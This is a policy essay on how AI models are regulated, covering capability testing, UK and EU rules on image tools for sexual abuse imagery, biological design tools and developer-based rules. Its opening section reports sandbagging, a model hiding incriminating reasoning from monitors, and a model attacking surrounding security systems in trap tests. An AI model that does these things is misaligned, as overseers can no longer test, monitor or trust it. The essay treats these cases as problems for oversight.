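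Testers may also fail to draw out an ability the model has, just as a poor harness can lower a model's score on a puzzle benchmark. Tests can therefore show that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one. Suppose a model breaks into a certain kind of system on 1% of attempts. It would have an 82% chance of failing all 20 test runs, and the testers would probably report that it lacked the ability. An attacker who made 1,000 attempts would almost certainly succeed. Testers would need about 300 failures in a row to be 95% confident that the true rate is below 1%, and the result would apply only to the prompts and tools they used.

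Restricting a model when tests can't rule out a danger adds a safety margin, which protects against a moderate failure by the testers. On 7 August, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out a Critical rating for Astra, and it gave Astra that rating more than three weeks later. A margin also restricts some models that turn out to be harmless, and nobody knows how wide it should be, since that depends on abilities the testers haven't found.

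A model may also recognise a test and do badly on purpose, which researchers call *sandbagging*. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could underperform undetected when testers told it to. The company's monitors read the model's written reasoning, and Astra was better than its predecessor at controlling that reasoning and less likely to include anything incriminating in it. OpenAI stresses that these results come mostly from tests in which it told the model to evade the monitors, and that Astra otherwise broke safety restrictions less often. The results therefore show that Astra can hide an ability, but don't establish that it does so unprompted.

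The same doubt affects reassuring results. OpenAI set traps to see whether its models would attack the surrounding security systems instead of solving a very hard task. GPT-5.6 Sol attempted an attack in 56% of tests and Astra in none. That is a large improvement if Astra believed the situation was real, but a model that recognised the trap would also have made no attempt. Making tests look more like ordinary use reduces this problem, but it becomes less effective as models get better at noticing small differences, and a regulator can't easily tell when that has happened.

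Finally, a model can gain abilities after it has passed a test, when users connect it to new tools, fine-tune it or find better ways to prompt it. A general measure of capability doesn't solve this. InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026) describes an OpenAI proposal to base limits on superhuman AI partly on *perplexity*, a measure of how well a model predicts text. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the measure misses gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning and is hard to compare between companies.

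Repeated testing works reasonably well for a hosted model, because the company can restrict a function as soon as a new test reveals a danger. Anthropic's draft would require periodic evaluations and a report of any imminent risk within 72 hours of an assessment, but a new technique could go unnoticed between assessments. Before publishing weights, a developer can fine-tune a copy for hacking or biology to see how dangerous others could make it. This test covers only the methods available at the time, and testing after release can do little more than warn defenders.

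## Small image models and sexual abuse imagery

NTIA gives sexual abuse imagery as an example of a risk that a numerical cut-off can miss. In a footnote, it cites Stable Diffusion 3, a family of image generators with 800 million to 8 billion parameters. Even the largest is below the 10-billion-parameter cut-off, and the compute thresholds now in law don't cover models of this kind either.

A fake sexual image harms the person it shows once it looks real, and small models can make images that realistic. A larger model might make a sharper picture, but that adds little to the harm. By contrast, helping someone hack a network or build a weapon takes knowledge and many steps of reasoning, which larger models tend to handle better.

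Small models are also easier to misuse in private. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the Stable Diffusion 3 models take up 1.6 to 16 gigabytes, so a good gaming computer can run them. Specialising one also takes little extra training, because it can already generate images of people.

### What the figures count

Most British figures come from the Internet Watch Foundation (IWF), a charity that finds and assesses child abuse imagery online. The UK government published several of them in its May 2026 factsheet on the *Crime and Policing Act 2026*. The table's figures for AI reports come from Briefly's *Tech companies and UK child safety agencies to test AI tools' ability*, a summary of a press report.

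| Figure | What it counts |
|---|---|
| More than 15,000 | AI-generated images and videos that the IWF assessed in 2024 and 2025 together |
| 3,443 | AI-generated child abuse videos that it identified in 2025 |
| 426, up from 199 in 2024 | Reports of AI-generated CSAM in 2025 |
| 311,610 | All reports in 2025 that it confirmed as CSAM or linked to it, with or without AI |
| 128 | Named victims whose likeness appeared in specialised models linked from a single web page |

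The factsheet gives the rise in videos as 26,385%, which works out to an increase from 13 the year before. The percentage is not very informative with so small a base, but going from 13 videos to thousands in a year is still a large increase. By contrast, AI accounts for well under 1% of reports, though reports and files are different units, since one report can concern a web page with many images. The counts are better read as a minimum because they also leave out pictures that never leave the computer they were made on.

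The AI material was also more severe. The IWF put 65% of the AI videos and 33% of the AI images in the worst legal category. The factsheet gives lower shares for other material, 46% and 23%, though the image and video labels seem to be swapped in that comparison.

Figures for adult victims are less precise. Entrevue's *Sexual Deepfakes* (2026) reports that Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, contributed to millions of sexually explicit images made without consent, including some of minors. It also mentions a German study that linked fifty members of the European Parliament to pornographic deepfakes.

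### The UK rules on purpose

A legislature can define the class by a tool's purpose instead of its size. Under section 72 of the UK's *Crime and Policing Act 2026*, it is an offence to make, adapt, possess, supply or offer to supply a "thing" for creating CSAM images or making them easier to create. The word "thing" covers programs, electronic files and services, so a small file that only modifies another model could count.

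Prosecutors have to prove the tool's purpose, but they don't have to prove that anyone made an image with it. People accused of possessing or supplying such a tool have a defence if they prove they didn't know what it was and had no reason to suspect. People who received the tool without asking for it also have a defence if they didn't keep it for an unreasonable time. If a company commits the offence, directors and managers who consented to it or connived at it are liable too.

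This offence may not yet be in force. According to *Crime and Policing Act 2026* (2026), a briefing by the law firm DWF, the Act received Royal Assent on 29 April, but only some provisions took effect on 29 June. In late August, the official text of Part 5 still marked section 72 as "prospective", meaning not in force.

A companion offence in section 99 of the Act did start on 29 June. It covers tools for making fake intimate images and depends less on the maker's intent. The test is whether a reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for that use, so a website disclaimer isn't decisive. The accused has a defence if they prove that they took all reasonable steps to prevent use without consent. Possessing the tool is not in itself an offence. In February, the *Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 (Commencement No. 5) Regulations 2026* had already brought into force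 an offence for users who create or request such an image of an adult.

### The EU rule on output and safeguards

The EU's bans came from the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the AI Act. According to Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, the European Commission's proposal of November 2025 did not include them, and the Council and Parliament added them during the negotiations. In *Perspectives on Article 5 AI Omnibus*, Podgoršek and Vieth-Ditlmann (2026) argued for the bans on behalf of the campaign group AlgorithmWatch, saying that existing EU law mainly addressed how such images spread on platforms and did little about the tools that make them.

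The final text, the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), bans AI systems that generate CSAM. It also bans systems that generate realistic material showing an identifiable person's intimate parts, or that person in sexually explicit activity, without explicit consent. Both bans have applied since 2 December 2026, according to the European Commission's *EU ban on AI ‘nudification’ apps starts to apply*.

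A provider, meaning whoever puts the system on the market or into service, breaks the rule if it offers a system intended for such material. It also breaks the rule if it offers a general system without reasonable and adequate safeguards against such material when that material is a "reasonably foreseeable and reproducible outcome".

A rule based on output alone would cover nearly every good image generator, because drawing realistic people is a general skill. With its condition about safeguards, the EU rule leaves developers free to build that skill and prohibits a general system only if its provider has failed to safeguard it properly. This rule matches the danger much more closely than a limit on parameter count would, and it covers small models as easily as large ones.

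It is also far less precise. If a service produces forbidden material in one of every 10,000 attempts to obtain it, a million attempts would yield about 100 images. The provider could say that its safeguards had "sufficiently reduced" the likelihood, as the regulation requires, and a victim could reply that 100 images are plainly reproducible. A company may not know whether its safeguards are adequate until a court rules on them.

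| | UK, tools for CSAM | UK, tools for fake intimate images | EU bans |
|---|---|---|---|
| What the authorities must show | Someone made or adapted the tool to create CSAM | A reasonable person would consider that the accused made or supplied the tool for such images | The provider intended such output, or it is foreseeable and reproducible and safeguards are inadequate |
| Developer | Liable if the tool has that purpose | Liable, with a defence of all reasonable steps | Liable in either case |
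| Hosting site | Exempt if it didn't know and removes the tool promptly once it does | Same exemption | Depends on its role; other EU law covers platforms |
| User | Liable for possessing the tool; making the images is already a crime | Liable under the separate offence of creating or requesting an image | Liable for using a system for this purpose |
| Maximum penalty | 5 years in prison | 3 years in prison | €35 million or, for a company, 7% of worldwide turnover |

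Euronews (2026) lists users among those the EU ban affects. But the AI Act generally exempts people who use AI for purely personal, non-professional purposes from the duties it places on users. Someone who makes these images at home therefore probably falls under national criminal law instead.

### General models and the people who adapt them

A rule based on a model's purpose leaves a gap when a developer releases a general image model for lawful uses and someone else specialises it for abuse. The UK offence covers the person who specialises the model. The government's factsheet says the offence "will not criminalise AI developers". Section 72 contains no exemption for them, but the offence doesn't cover developers of general models because those models aren't made for abuse imagery. A developer that publishes a model with no safeguards, knowing that people misuse similar models, probably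 wouldn't be covered either.

The EU rule partly covers that developer. Under the regulation's recitals, which explain how to read the rules, safeguards should withstand foreseeable circumvention "without significant technical modification". A provider therefore has to plan for users who reword a refused request, but probably not for users who retrain the model. It is less clear how the rule applies when a developer ships a separate filter with open weights and users don't run it. If skipping the filter is not a significant modification, the filter gives little legal protection, and developers of open image models will have to rely on whatever safeguards they can build into the weights. A rule that looks narrow would then seriously restrict open image models. The Commission's draft guidelines are open for comment until 8 January 2027, according to The Brussels Times' *EU bans non-consensual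 AI-generated nudes amid gender violence pushback* (2026), so the final version could settle this.

Neither approach does much about copies that people have already downloaded. Once section 72 is in force, it will be a crime in the UK to keep a model specialised for CSAM, even one downloaded years earlier, but the police will have to find the copy to enforce the law. The general model it came from remains legal to own. The EU bans cover marketing and use, but not possession.

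Hosted services are easier to deal with because the company still controls the model. The EU's second test fits Grok well because it is a general chatbot that nobody built for this purpose. Philipp Hacker, a law professor quoted in Entrevue, expects the ban to "at least force large companies to think more about protective measures". UKTN's *New law cracks down on misogynistic abuse online* (2026) reports that the UK's new Act requires chatbots such as Grok to protect users from illegal content.

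A restriction that defines a class by output must also define which outputs count. The Grok images that caused international outrage included fake pictures of Sweden's deputy prime minister, Ebba Busch, in a bikini, according to UA.News' *EU ban on sexualized deepfakes takes effect*. The EU ban excludes partly nude pictures that reveal no intimate parts, so a tool limited to bikini pictures could stay legal. The person shown must also be identifiable for the ban to apply. Belén Luna Sanz, a digital rights advocate quoted in Attack of the Fanboy's *The EU is banning nudify apps starting in December*, thinks this standard is too hard for victims to meet. Without these limits, though, the ban would start to cover swimwear advertising and life drawing.

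### Cleaning the training data

Removing sexual material from the training data is one of the few safeguards that stay with a model after its weights are public. The EU regulation lists data cleaning first among possible measures, ahead of training the model to refuse requests and filtering its output. It gives no figures for how well cleaning works, and a measure is adequate only if it matches the state of the art and demonstrably prevents or sufficiently reduces such output.

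Cleaning is probably not enough for open-weight models. Offenders already take off-the-shelf models and train them further, as the UK factsheet describes, and this can restore what the developer removed. Cleaning should still stop casual users who download a model and type a request. That helps when misuse takes no skill, as with apps that undress people in photographs, but a few determined offenders can adapt a model once and sell it to many others.

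### Removal by hosting sites

The sites that host specialised models seem a good place to intervene because users get the models there, but the evidence so far is discouraging. According to Stan (2026), in *Hugging Face hosts the AI that undresses people, report finds*, the European watchdog AI Forensics tested nine of the leading image tools on Hugging Face, and seven undressed a woman in response to a plain request. Only 3% of tools had any moderation, a share that must come from a larger sample than those nine. The test covers what was available in July 2026 and doesn't measure how quickly the site removes a tool after a complaint.

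Both UK offences exempt a host that didn't know what a user had uploaded and that removes it promptly on finding out. This is fair to a site with millions of files, but it gives the site little reason to check them. A host that never checks its image tools keeps the exemption until somebody complains, whereas checking would oblige it to act on any illegal tools it found.

On the day the bans took effect, the Commission also used the EU's platform law, the Digital Services Act, to ask Google Play, Apple's App Store, Google Search and Meta what they were doing about undressing apps, The Brussels Times reports. Nine of the ten most popular undressing websites in the EU were still accessible that day, according to the think tank Agora Digitale Transformation, whose finding UA.News relays from Politico. One day is too short a trial for any law, but better drafting wouldn't have closed those sites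 without regulators to enforce it. Fifteen months after the deadline, Austria, Belgium and Croatia had still not appointed the regulators who are supposed to enforce the AI Act, and eleven other countries had made only temporary appointments.

### The legal risk of testing

A rule based on output requires people to test what models produce, and testing for CSAM can itself be a crime. In the UK it is illegal to create or possess CSAM, including AI-generated CSAM, so a researcher who checks whether a model will produce it risks committing an offence if it does. Section 72 adds a second risk, because the researcher may need to possess a specialised model to study it.

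The Act's defences for this offence cover the intelligence agencies, work for the communications regulator Ofcom, and acts done to prevent, detect or investigate crime. None of them mentions research. An academic could argue that testing helps to prevent crime, but would have to prove it as a defendant in a criminal court. The government plans to use a separate power to authorise designated AI companies and child safety organisations to examine models. This should work for a large developer with lawyers, but less well for an independent researcher without a designation who wants to check that developer's claims.

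The EU regulation exempts activity for which national law provides a defence. Its recitals give the example of legitimate *red-teaming* (attacking a system to find its weaknesses) to assess compliance with the ban. Because the defence depends on national law, the same test could be lawful in one member state and a crime in another.

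## Biological models and limits based on training data

Like image generators, *biological design tools* can be small enough for general thresholds to miss. These specialised models predict or design proteins, DNA or RNA. Many work much like language models but learn from sequences of amino acids (the building blocks of proteins) or nucleotides (the letters of DNA) instead of words. For example, AlphaFold 2 predicts a protein's three-dimensional shape from its sequence, and ProGen generates new protein sequences.

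Biologists use these tools to develop vaccines, drugs and gene therapies. Evo 2, a DNA model built by the nonprofit Arc Institute with Nvidia, predicted with over 90% accuracy which mutations in a gene linked to breast cancer are harmful, according to the institute's announcement, *AI can now model and design the genetic code* (2025). But a tool that helps vaccine developers understand how a virus spreads could also help someone design a more harmful one.

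### Why general thresholds miss these tools

NTIA noted that some biological design tools have only hundreds of millions of parameters, far fewer than Executive Order 14110 required for the class of models it defined. Restrictions based on most language-model benchmarks would also miss such tools. A model that only outputs protein sequences, for example, can't answer MMLU's multiple-choice questions, fix the software bugs in SWE-bench, or be ranked on a chatbot leaderboard.

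Even among biological models, size is an unreliable guide to capability. The Nuclear Threat Initiative, a nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, cites a comparison in its *AIxBio Horizon Scan Spring 2026* in which general-purpose DNA models were worse than specialised ones at predicting gene activity, although further training might close the gap. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* reports that experts suspect a shortage of data holds these models back more than a shortage of compute. If they are right, a compute limit is based on the less important input.

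### The 10^23 line

Executive Order 14110 set a separate compute threshold for biological models. Developers had to report any model trained on "primarily biological sequence data" with more than 10^23 operations. This was a thousandth of the general threshold, which makes some sense because biological models usually need far less compute. Four models in the table used more than 10^23 operations.

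| Model | Training compute (FLOP) | Multiple of 10^23 | Mainly biological sequences? |
|---|---|---|---|
| xTrimoPGLM-100B | 6 × 10^23 | 6 | Yes |
| Galactica-120B | More than 10^23 | More than 1 | No |
| ESM3, largest version | More than 10^24 | More than 10 | Yes |
| Evo 2, largest version | About 2 × 10^24 | About 20 | Yes |

The first two figures come from Epoch AI's *Biological Sequence Models in the Context of the AI Directives*, which surveyed nearly a hundred models soon after the order. The figure for ESM3, a protein model, comes from Biohub's *ESM3*. Asimov Press' *Evo 2 Can Design Entire Genomes* puts Evo 2 at about twice that. The usual formula gives a similar figure for Evo 2, since 6 × 40 billion parameters × 9.3 trillion tokens is 2.2 × 10^24.

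xTrimoPGLM-100B was the only mainly biological model that Epoch AI named above the compute threshold in President Biden's executive order. Tsinghua University and the Chinese company BioMap had finished training it in June 2023, four months before Biden signed the order, so the order could do little about it. Over a dozen models were within a factor of ten of the threshold. Training compute for biological models had grown 8 to 10 times a year on average, which suggested that many successors would soon cross the threshold. But Villalobos and Atanasov later found in *Announcing Expanded Biology AI Coverage* that most of this growth had come between 2017 and 2021 and that it had slowed since.

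Another weakness of the threshold of 10^23 operations is that it would cover the version of ESM3 that its developer, EvolutionaryScale, controls and almost certainly miss the one that people can download. *A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) describes how the company offers ESM3 through an API and openly provides a smaller version for academic research. The smaller version has 1.4 billion parameters, so by the usual formula, EvolutionaryScale would need to train it on about 12 trillion tokens to reach the threshold, which is more than Evo 2's entire training set.

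### What "primarily" left open

The order did not define "primarily". If it means more than half of the training data, a developer could train a model on a great deal of biology and avoid the special threshold by adding enough text. For example, Galactica-120B, a language model for science, used more than 10^23 operations and was trained on large biological databases, but biology made up only a minority of its training data. Epoch AI concluded that the special threshold probably didn't apply to it.

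A larger model could train on far more biological data. Epoch AI estimates that public databases hold about 7 billion protein sequences, and that a model trained with 10^25 operations typically learns from around 10 trillion tokens. If the sequences averaged 250 tokens each, they would total 1.75 trillion tokens, or 17.5% of the training data. The model could learn from all of these sequences and still fall below both thresholds, because its data would be mostly text and its compute would be a tenth of 10^26 operations.

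Lowering the share would close this gap but cover many more language models, since scientific text and databases often contain some sequences. China's draft export catalogue uses a much lower share of 0.1% for its category of "important data". Neither percentage distinguishes dangerous sequences from harmless ones. A few thousand sequences from dangerous viruses would be a negligible share of 10 trillion tokens, while a model trained only on plant proteins would have 100% biological training data.

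### After the order

The 10^23 threshold lapsed with the order in January 2025. Thirty days later, Arc Institute released Evo 2 with its weights, code and training data. The general compute thresholds in later laws are too high to replace the lapsed one. Evo 2 used about a fifth of the compute set by the EU's threshold and a fiftieth of the compute set by the threshold in the American state laws.

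Federal policy has since concentrated on experiments. According to *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), Executive Order 14292 (2025) led to rules in July 2026 that bar federal support for defined forms of dangerous gain-of-function research (experiments that make a pathogen more harmful). The rules also set up risk-based oversight of other life-sciences research. The voluntary June 2026 order on frontier models adds little coverage of biological design tools because it selects models by their hacking ability.

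### Leaving dangerous sequences out

A developer can try to limit a biological model's abilities by choosing its training data. Evo 2's developers excluded data on pathogens that infect humans and other complex organisms, and EvolutionaryScale excluded viral proteins from ESM3's training data. *Securing Dual-Use Pathogen Data of Concern* (Bloomfield, Berke and colleagues, 2026) reports that both filtered models did worse on tests involving the excluded viruses.

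For most biologists, the loss is probably small. Evo 2 achieved its breast cancer result after training on the filtered data. Epoch AI found that viral proteins made up about 2% of the entries in one major database (roughly 5 million out of 252 million), and only some came from known pathogens. The loss mainly affects people who study viruses, including vaccine developers.

For open-weight models, however, the protection may not last, because users can train the model further, as they do with image generators. In an experiment that Bloomfield and colleagues cite, researchers trained Evo 2 further on the kind of viral data its developers had left out, and it became better at predicting viral sequences it had not seen. The experiment measured only how well Evo 2 predicts biological sequences and their properties, so it doesn't show that anyone can use such a model to make a working pathogen.

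A developer can better protect a filtered model by keeping its weights private, since it then decides who may train the model further and on what data. This is no longer possible for Evo 2, because its weights are already public. Arc Institute's *Evo 2*, a review of the model's first year, reports more than 100,000 downloads of the models on Hugging Face and more than 48,000 of the training data, though many of these may be repeat downloads by the same laboratories.

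### Controlling the data instead of the model

If later training can undo the filtering, one response is to control the data needed for that training. More than 100 researchers endorsed a call for data controls after a 2025 conference marking 50 years since scientists met at Asilomar, California, to set rules for genetic engineering. Bloomfield and colleagues turned this general call into a proposal with five *Biosecurity Data Levels*.

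Most biological data would be at level 0, with no restrictions. Levels 1 to 4 would cover certain data about viruses, with stricter controls for data that could teach a model more about what makes a virus dangerous. At level 1, providers would manage access and record who used the data. Level 2 would add identity checks for researchers, level 3 would add approval of the intended use, and level 4 would add advance screening. Researchers using data from the top two levels would work in a *trusted research environment*, a secure system to which they send their code. The data stay inside, and staff check the results before releasing them.

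The proposal covers only newly created data. This avoids a futile attempt to withdraw files that laboratories around the world already have, but the controls would do little about models built from existing data. The proposal's value therefore depends on how much new data would add. Bloomfield and colleagues expect laboratory measurements of how viruses behave to matter most, because this behaviour is hard to infer from genetic sequences alone. They concede that several models already predict viral fitness from sequences without such measurements, and that the proposal's levels would need revision if models can generalise well from sequences.

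It is also unclear which organisms' data to restrict. All life shares common ancestry, so a model might learn something about human viruses from distantly related organisms. *We need more empirical research on biological AI model safety* points out that restricting viral data may achieve little if this transfer is strong. If it is weak, a narrow restriction could reduce the risk without affecting most research. Jaime Yassif of the Nuclear Threat Initiative calls it an open question whether controls can focus on human pathogens or must cover broader biological data. She favours different levels of access in either case.

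Bloomfield and colleagues want an independent Pathogen Data Board to write objective rules, with deadlines for decisions and a right of appeal. These conditions are reasonable because US committees that control access to human genetic data can take months to answer a request. The rules would bind privately funded scientists as well as those with federal grants. The US National Institutes of Health could introduce a version without Congress, but its rules have usually applied only to institutions that receive its funding.

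The proposal also competes with plans to use more scientific data for AI. Axios' *AI's big biosecurity blind spot* (2026) contrasts it with the White House's Genesis Mission, which aims to train AI systems on massive scientific datasets. The two plans could coexist if the restricted share of the data stays small. *Securing the U.S. Bioeconomy* (Judd, 2026) proposes bringing federal biological data together under a single set of access levels, which would make the data easier for researchers to use and easier to protect.

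The strongest practical objection to data access controls is that they could slow the response to a new outbreak. *Would data access controls have slowed the COVID-19 response?* (2026), a generally admiring article, examines how the data levels would have worked in the first days of the pandemic, when scientists everywhere needed information about a new virus. Bloomfield and colleagues would lift restrictions on any pathogen causing a significant, ongoing outbreak. That should work once officials recognise the outbreak, but fast sharing may be most useful in the days before they do. An automatic exemption for unexplained clusters of disease would help more than one that requires a board to meet first.

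### How many tools, and how many are open

Villalobos and Atanasov's 2025 dataset covers more than 360 biological models. Fewer than 3%, or about ten, had any safeguard, such as data filtering, a risk evaluation or access controls. The most capable models tended to have more safeguards, so the percentage somewhat overstates the problem. In an earlier, smaller survey, Epoch AI found that the vast majority of developers made their code and weights freely available.

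Most of these models probably don't need safeguards. The 2025 Global Risk Index, produced by the research organisation RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, gives a better indication of how many do. According to RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*, the index rated 13 of 57 state-of-the-art tools red, meaning high concern, and another 15 amber, meaning they need individual follow-up. Eight of the 13 red tools were fully open, so managed access can achieve little for their current versions.

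The 28 red and amber tools make up 49% of the sample. That share cannot be applied to all biological models, because the index covered only advanced ones, but it suggests that a rule limited to advanced tools would still have many cases to assess. RAND is building an observatory to keep the ratings current and a calculator that developers can use to estimate the risk of their own tools.

### Managed access and the case against it

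Carter and Butchello propose that developers match access to risk. Their four-level framework sets looser requirements for people who use a tool through an API, where the developer can monitor requests.

| Risk level | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|
| 1, very low | Everyone | Everyone |
| 2, low | Identifiable, legitimate users | Everyone |
| 3, medium | Legitimate users with a reason to use it | Identifiable, legitimate users |
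| 4, high | Legitimate users with a specific project that requires it | Legitimate users with a reason to use it |

At level 2, a check might involve only an institutional email address. At level 4, the developer would look at project plans and perhaps contact one of the applicant's colleagues. Carter and Butchello expect fewer tools at the two higher levels than at the lower ones.

Carter and Butchello's example of low risk is a broad model trained on many species, with no laboratory validation. Their high-risk example is a model trained on dangerous pathogens, whose developers have checked its predictions against new experimental data. The first kind of model usually takes more compute, so a compute threshold could cover it and miss the second. They do treat the ability to work across many organisms as one factor that can raise a tool's level, so size has some indirect relevance.

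Critics of restrictions argue that turning a computer design into a weapon takes much more work. Brian Hie, one of Evo 2's developers, acknowledged at the model's release that its generated genomes probably wouldn't function in living cells yet, according to The Decoder's *Evo 2 an AI model that understands the language of life*. Making a pathogen also takes laboratory skill, and novices in the randomised trial described earlier gained no clear benefit from language models.

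That is a good argument against panic over amateurs using chatbots, but a weaker one against managed access to a few specialised tools. The trial didn't test such tools, and trained biologists are most likely to benefit from them. Hie made his comment in February 2025, and by that September he and others had reported using genome models to design new bacteriophages, viruses that infect bacteria. That work makes the early limits of Evo 2 a poor basis for a permanent rule, though it doesn't show that a model can design a human pathogen, because bacteriophages don't infect people.

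Restrictions also hinder medical research. Scientists often need the full model to reproduce a result, adapt it to a new disease or find its mistakes. Carter and Butchello accept these as legitimate reasons for access, but someone still has to approve them. They warn that legitimacy checks tend to favour established institutions over newer or poorer ones, particularly in the Global South. An API can help researchers who lack powerful computers, but only while its owner keeps paying to run it.

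If 1,000 laboratories want a tool and each loses two weeks to an access check, the total delay is about 38 years of laboratory time. That delay may be reasonable for the most dangerous tools, but it would be absurd for a model that predicts the shapes of harmless proteins. The case for managed access therefore depends on placing few tools in the higher levels.

General AI agents make it harder to treat biological models as a separate class. Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) reports that language-model agents can already choose and operate some specialist tools, which may reduce the computing expertise that users need. An agent using a specialist tool might be able to do something that neither could do alone. A rule that requires testing the two separately could miss this, and one that covers every agent able to run scientific software would be very broad.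 Agents don't supply laboratory skill, so they weaken only part of the critics' argument.

### Control at DNA synthesis

Another approach is to regulate a later step, the purchase of DNA. Biologists often order DNA from companies that make it to specification, and these companies can check the order and the customer before shipping. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* favours making such screening mandatory. Screening applies equally to designs from a small open model, a large closed one or a textbook, so regulators do not have to decide which models to cover. NTIA similarly wrote, in more general terms, that limits on physical materials may be warranted where models help people create dangerous objects.

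Screening DNA orders also places the check at a step closer to the harm, so a scientist who uses a protein model to study existing data is never screened. For orders that resemble pathogens or toxins, DNA companies often ask for more than Carter and Butchello would at their highest level, including proof that the institution is legitimate and a biosafety officer's signature.

AI could weaken this control, because screening compares orders with known dangerous sequences and a model may produce a dangerous one that doesn't resemble any of them. Microsoft researchers studied this vulnerability and released some of their data and tools only under managed access, because these could help someone evade screening. One remedy is *functional screening*, which tries to predict what a sequence would do, whether or not it resembles a known threat. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* cites interviews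 with 130 people from universities, government and industry, who stressed the need for this kind of screening. Better biological models should improve such predictions, which is a reason to give screening companies access to tools that others can't freely download.

A strict screening rule in one country does little if suppliers elsewhere ignore it. An international meeting of AI safety experts in London in April 2026 therefore called for coordination on DNA screening, according to *An Early Warning of Emerging Biosecurity Risks in Frontier LLMs* (2026). Screening also doesn't cover biological tools that design small molecules, because people can make these without ordering DNA. Those tools need separate controls on chemicals.

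Governments can combine these controls. Suppose managed access stops half of all attempts at misuse, and DNA screening stops 80% of those that remain. Then 10% get through, compared with 20% under screening alone. The combined effect could be smaller in practice, because someone skilled enough to get around one control may also get around the other. *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (Axios, 2026) describes nine strategies from RAND's August 2026 report, which target a range of people who might misuse AI in this way. If screening is effective, governments could limit managed access to the few models whose added risk justifies the delay to research.

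## Limits aimed at one company or one named model

A law can also define the models it covers by who built them. It might apply to every company above a certain size, or to a single named company. Nobody then has to count parameters, estimate compute or run a test to find out whether the law applies.

### Regulating the developer

*Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Ball and Ramakrishnan, Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, July 2025) argues that rules for the most advanced AI should cover large developers instead of particular models or uses. Its sample wording would cover any developer that spent more than $1 billion on AI research and development in the previous calendar year, or plans to in the current one. Only work on general-purpose models counts, so a bank that spends heavily on fraud detection would not be covered. The figure is an illustration, and a legislature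 could choose another amount or count only spending on computing.

Their main argument is that the list of leading companies changes more slowly than the methods those companies use. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, which reasons at length before it answers, and a much smaller version, o1-mini. o1-mini outperformed many leading models at coding and mathematics, but its training almost certainly took fewer than the 10^26 operations that California's SB 1047 would have required for coverage. A test based on a company's spending would have covered OpenAI however it trained its models.

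A spending test also avoids some awkward questions about compute, such as whether repeated work counts when a training run fails and restarts from an earlier copy, or whether training ever ends for a model that keeps learning from its users. It also avoids the question of whether a company that slightly adjusts a model's weights has made a new model that needs new safety documents. Under a developer rule, a company could report at regular intervals on everything it is training, storing or running, so it would matter much less where one model ends and the next begins.

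Ball and Ramakrishnan object that danger-specific triggers give a company a reason not to look for dangerous abilities, because finding one would bring it under the law. A company that the law covers either way has less reason to avoid looking.

The proposal also covers conduct that isn't tied to a particular model. A company might guard a valuable training method so badly that a foreign government steals it, or fail to vet an employee who then sabotages its safety systems. It might use a powerful model only internally, for example to trade on financial markets, in which case a rule about releases wouldn't apply.

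American law treats banks and drugs differently for a similar reason. Regulators approve drugs one at a time, because a maker's later actions rarely make a pill more dangerous once it has left the factory. Many banking rules apply to the bank as a whole, because its products can quickly become risky if its internal controls fail. A hosted AI model is like the bank's products, since the company keeps running it and can change it at any time. Published weights are more like the pill, so the analogy supports a developer rule mainly for closed models.

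### Revenue tests in state law

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act already base their requirements partly on the company. Besides setting compute thresholds, both reserve their heaviest duties for developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. California counts revenue of every kind and includes a developer's affiliates, so a large retailer that trained a model above the compute threshold would have those duties too. Every developer of such a model must report serious incidents to the state, but only those above the revenue threshold must also publish a safety framework and send the state summaries of any assessments of catastrophic risk from using their models internally.

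The revenue test exempts startups, but revenue is a poor measure of danger. Heim and Koessler estimate that the computing for a run of 10^26 operations costs about $70 million. A laboratory with rich investors and no products could afford that and still have no revenue. A research-spending test would cover that laboratory only if its budget were large enough. At the same price per run, $1 billion would pay for the computing in 14 such runs.

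### Dangerous models from small developers

A small firm, a university or a foreign laboratory can also release a dangerous model. Evo 2's training compute, for example, would have cost about $1.4 million at Heim and Koessler's price. A foreign laboratory might spend enough to meet the test, but American officials can't inspect its offices or question its staff.

Ball and Ramakrishnan accept much of this. They limit their proposal to the frontier and leave specialised systems to other laws. They concede that a developer rule may not be enough if dangerous abilities spread to models well behind the frontier, and that they have no very good answer for those models. A second developer rule could work while only a few firms built them, but probably not for long. Strict limits on owning or using powerful models would threaten personal liberty and might fail without close cooperation between governments.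 They are more confident about making critical infrastructure harder to attack. They add that the largest developers would still need their own rules, because the most powerful systems would pose distinctive risks.

That is a good defence of reporting and security duties for large companies, but it doesn't help an official decide whether a startup may publish the weights of a small model that is good at hacking.

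Large companies might also try to avoid the rule by splitting their spending among subsidiaries. Ball and Ramakrishnan think the law can handle this, since banking and labour law already have tests for treating related companies as one. With so few firms at the frontier, this tactic would also be easy to spot.

### The letter of 12 June 2026

In June 2026 the US government restricted a far narrower class, two models from one company. Anthropic had released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 on 9 June. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that both use the same underlying model. Fable was for the general public and had strong safeguards against misuse for hacking. Mythos had fewer safeguards, and only a few trusted partners could use it for defensive work.

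Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick told Anthropic by letter that it needed a licence before any foreign person, including its own foreign employees, could have access to either model, inside or outside the United States. He cited the risk that military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern would deploy the models, according to Reuters' *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence*. He threatened "prompt criminal and civil penalties" if the company did not comply.

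Lutnick used an *is-informed letter*, which lets the Commerce Department privately tell a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The requirement starts immediately, without the public consultation that usually precedes a new rule. Just Security notes that the department had regularly used such letters to restrict sales of chips and chip-making equipment to China. But according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026), this was the first time the government had enforced export controls on access to an AI model.

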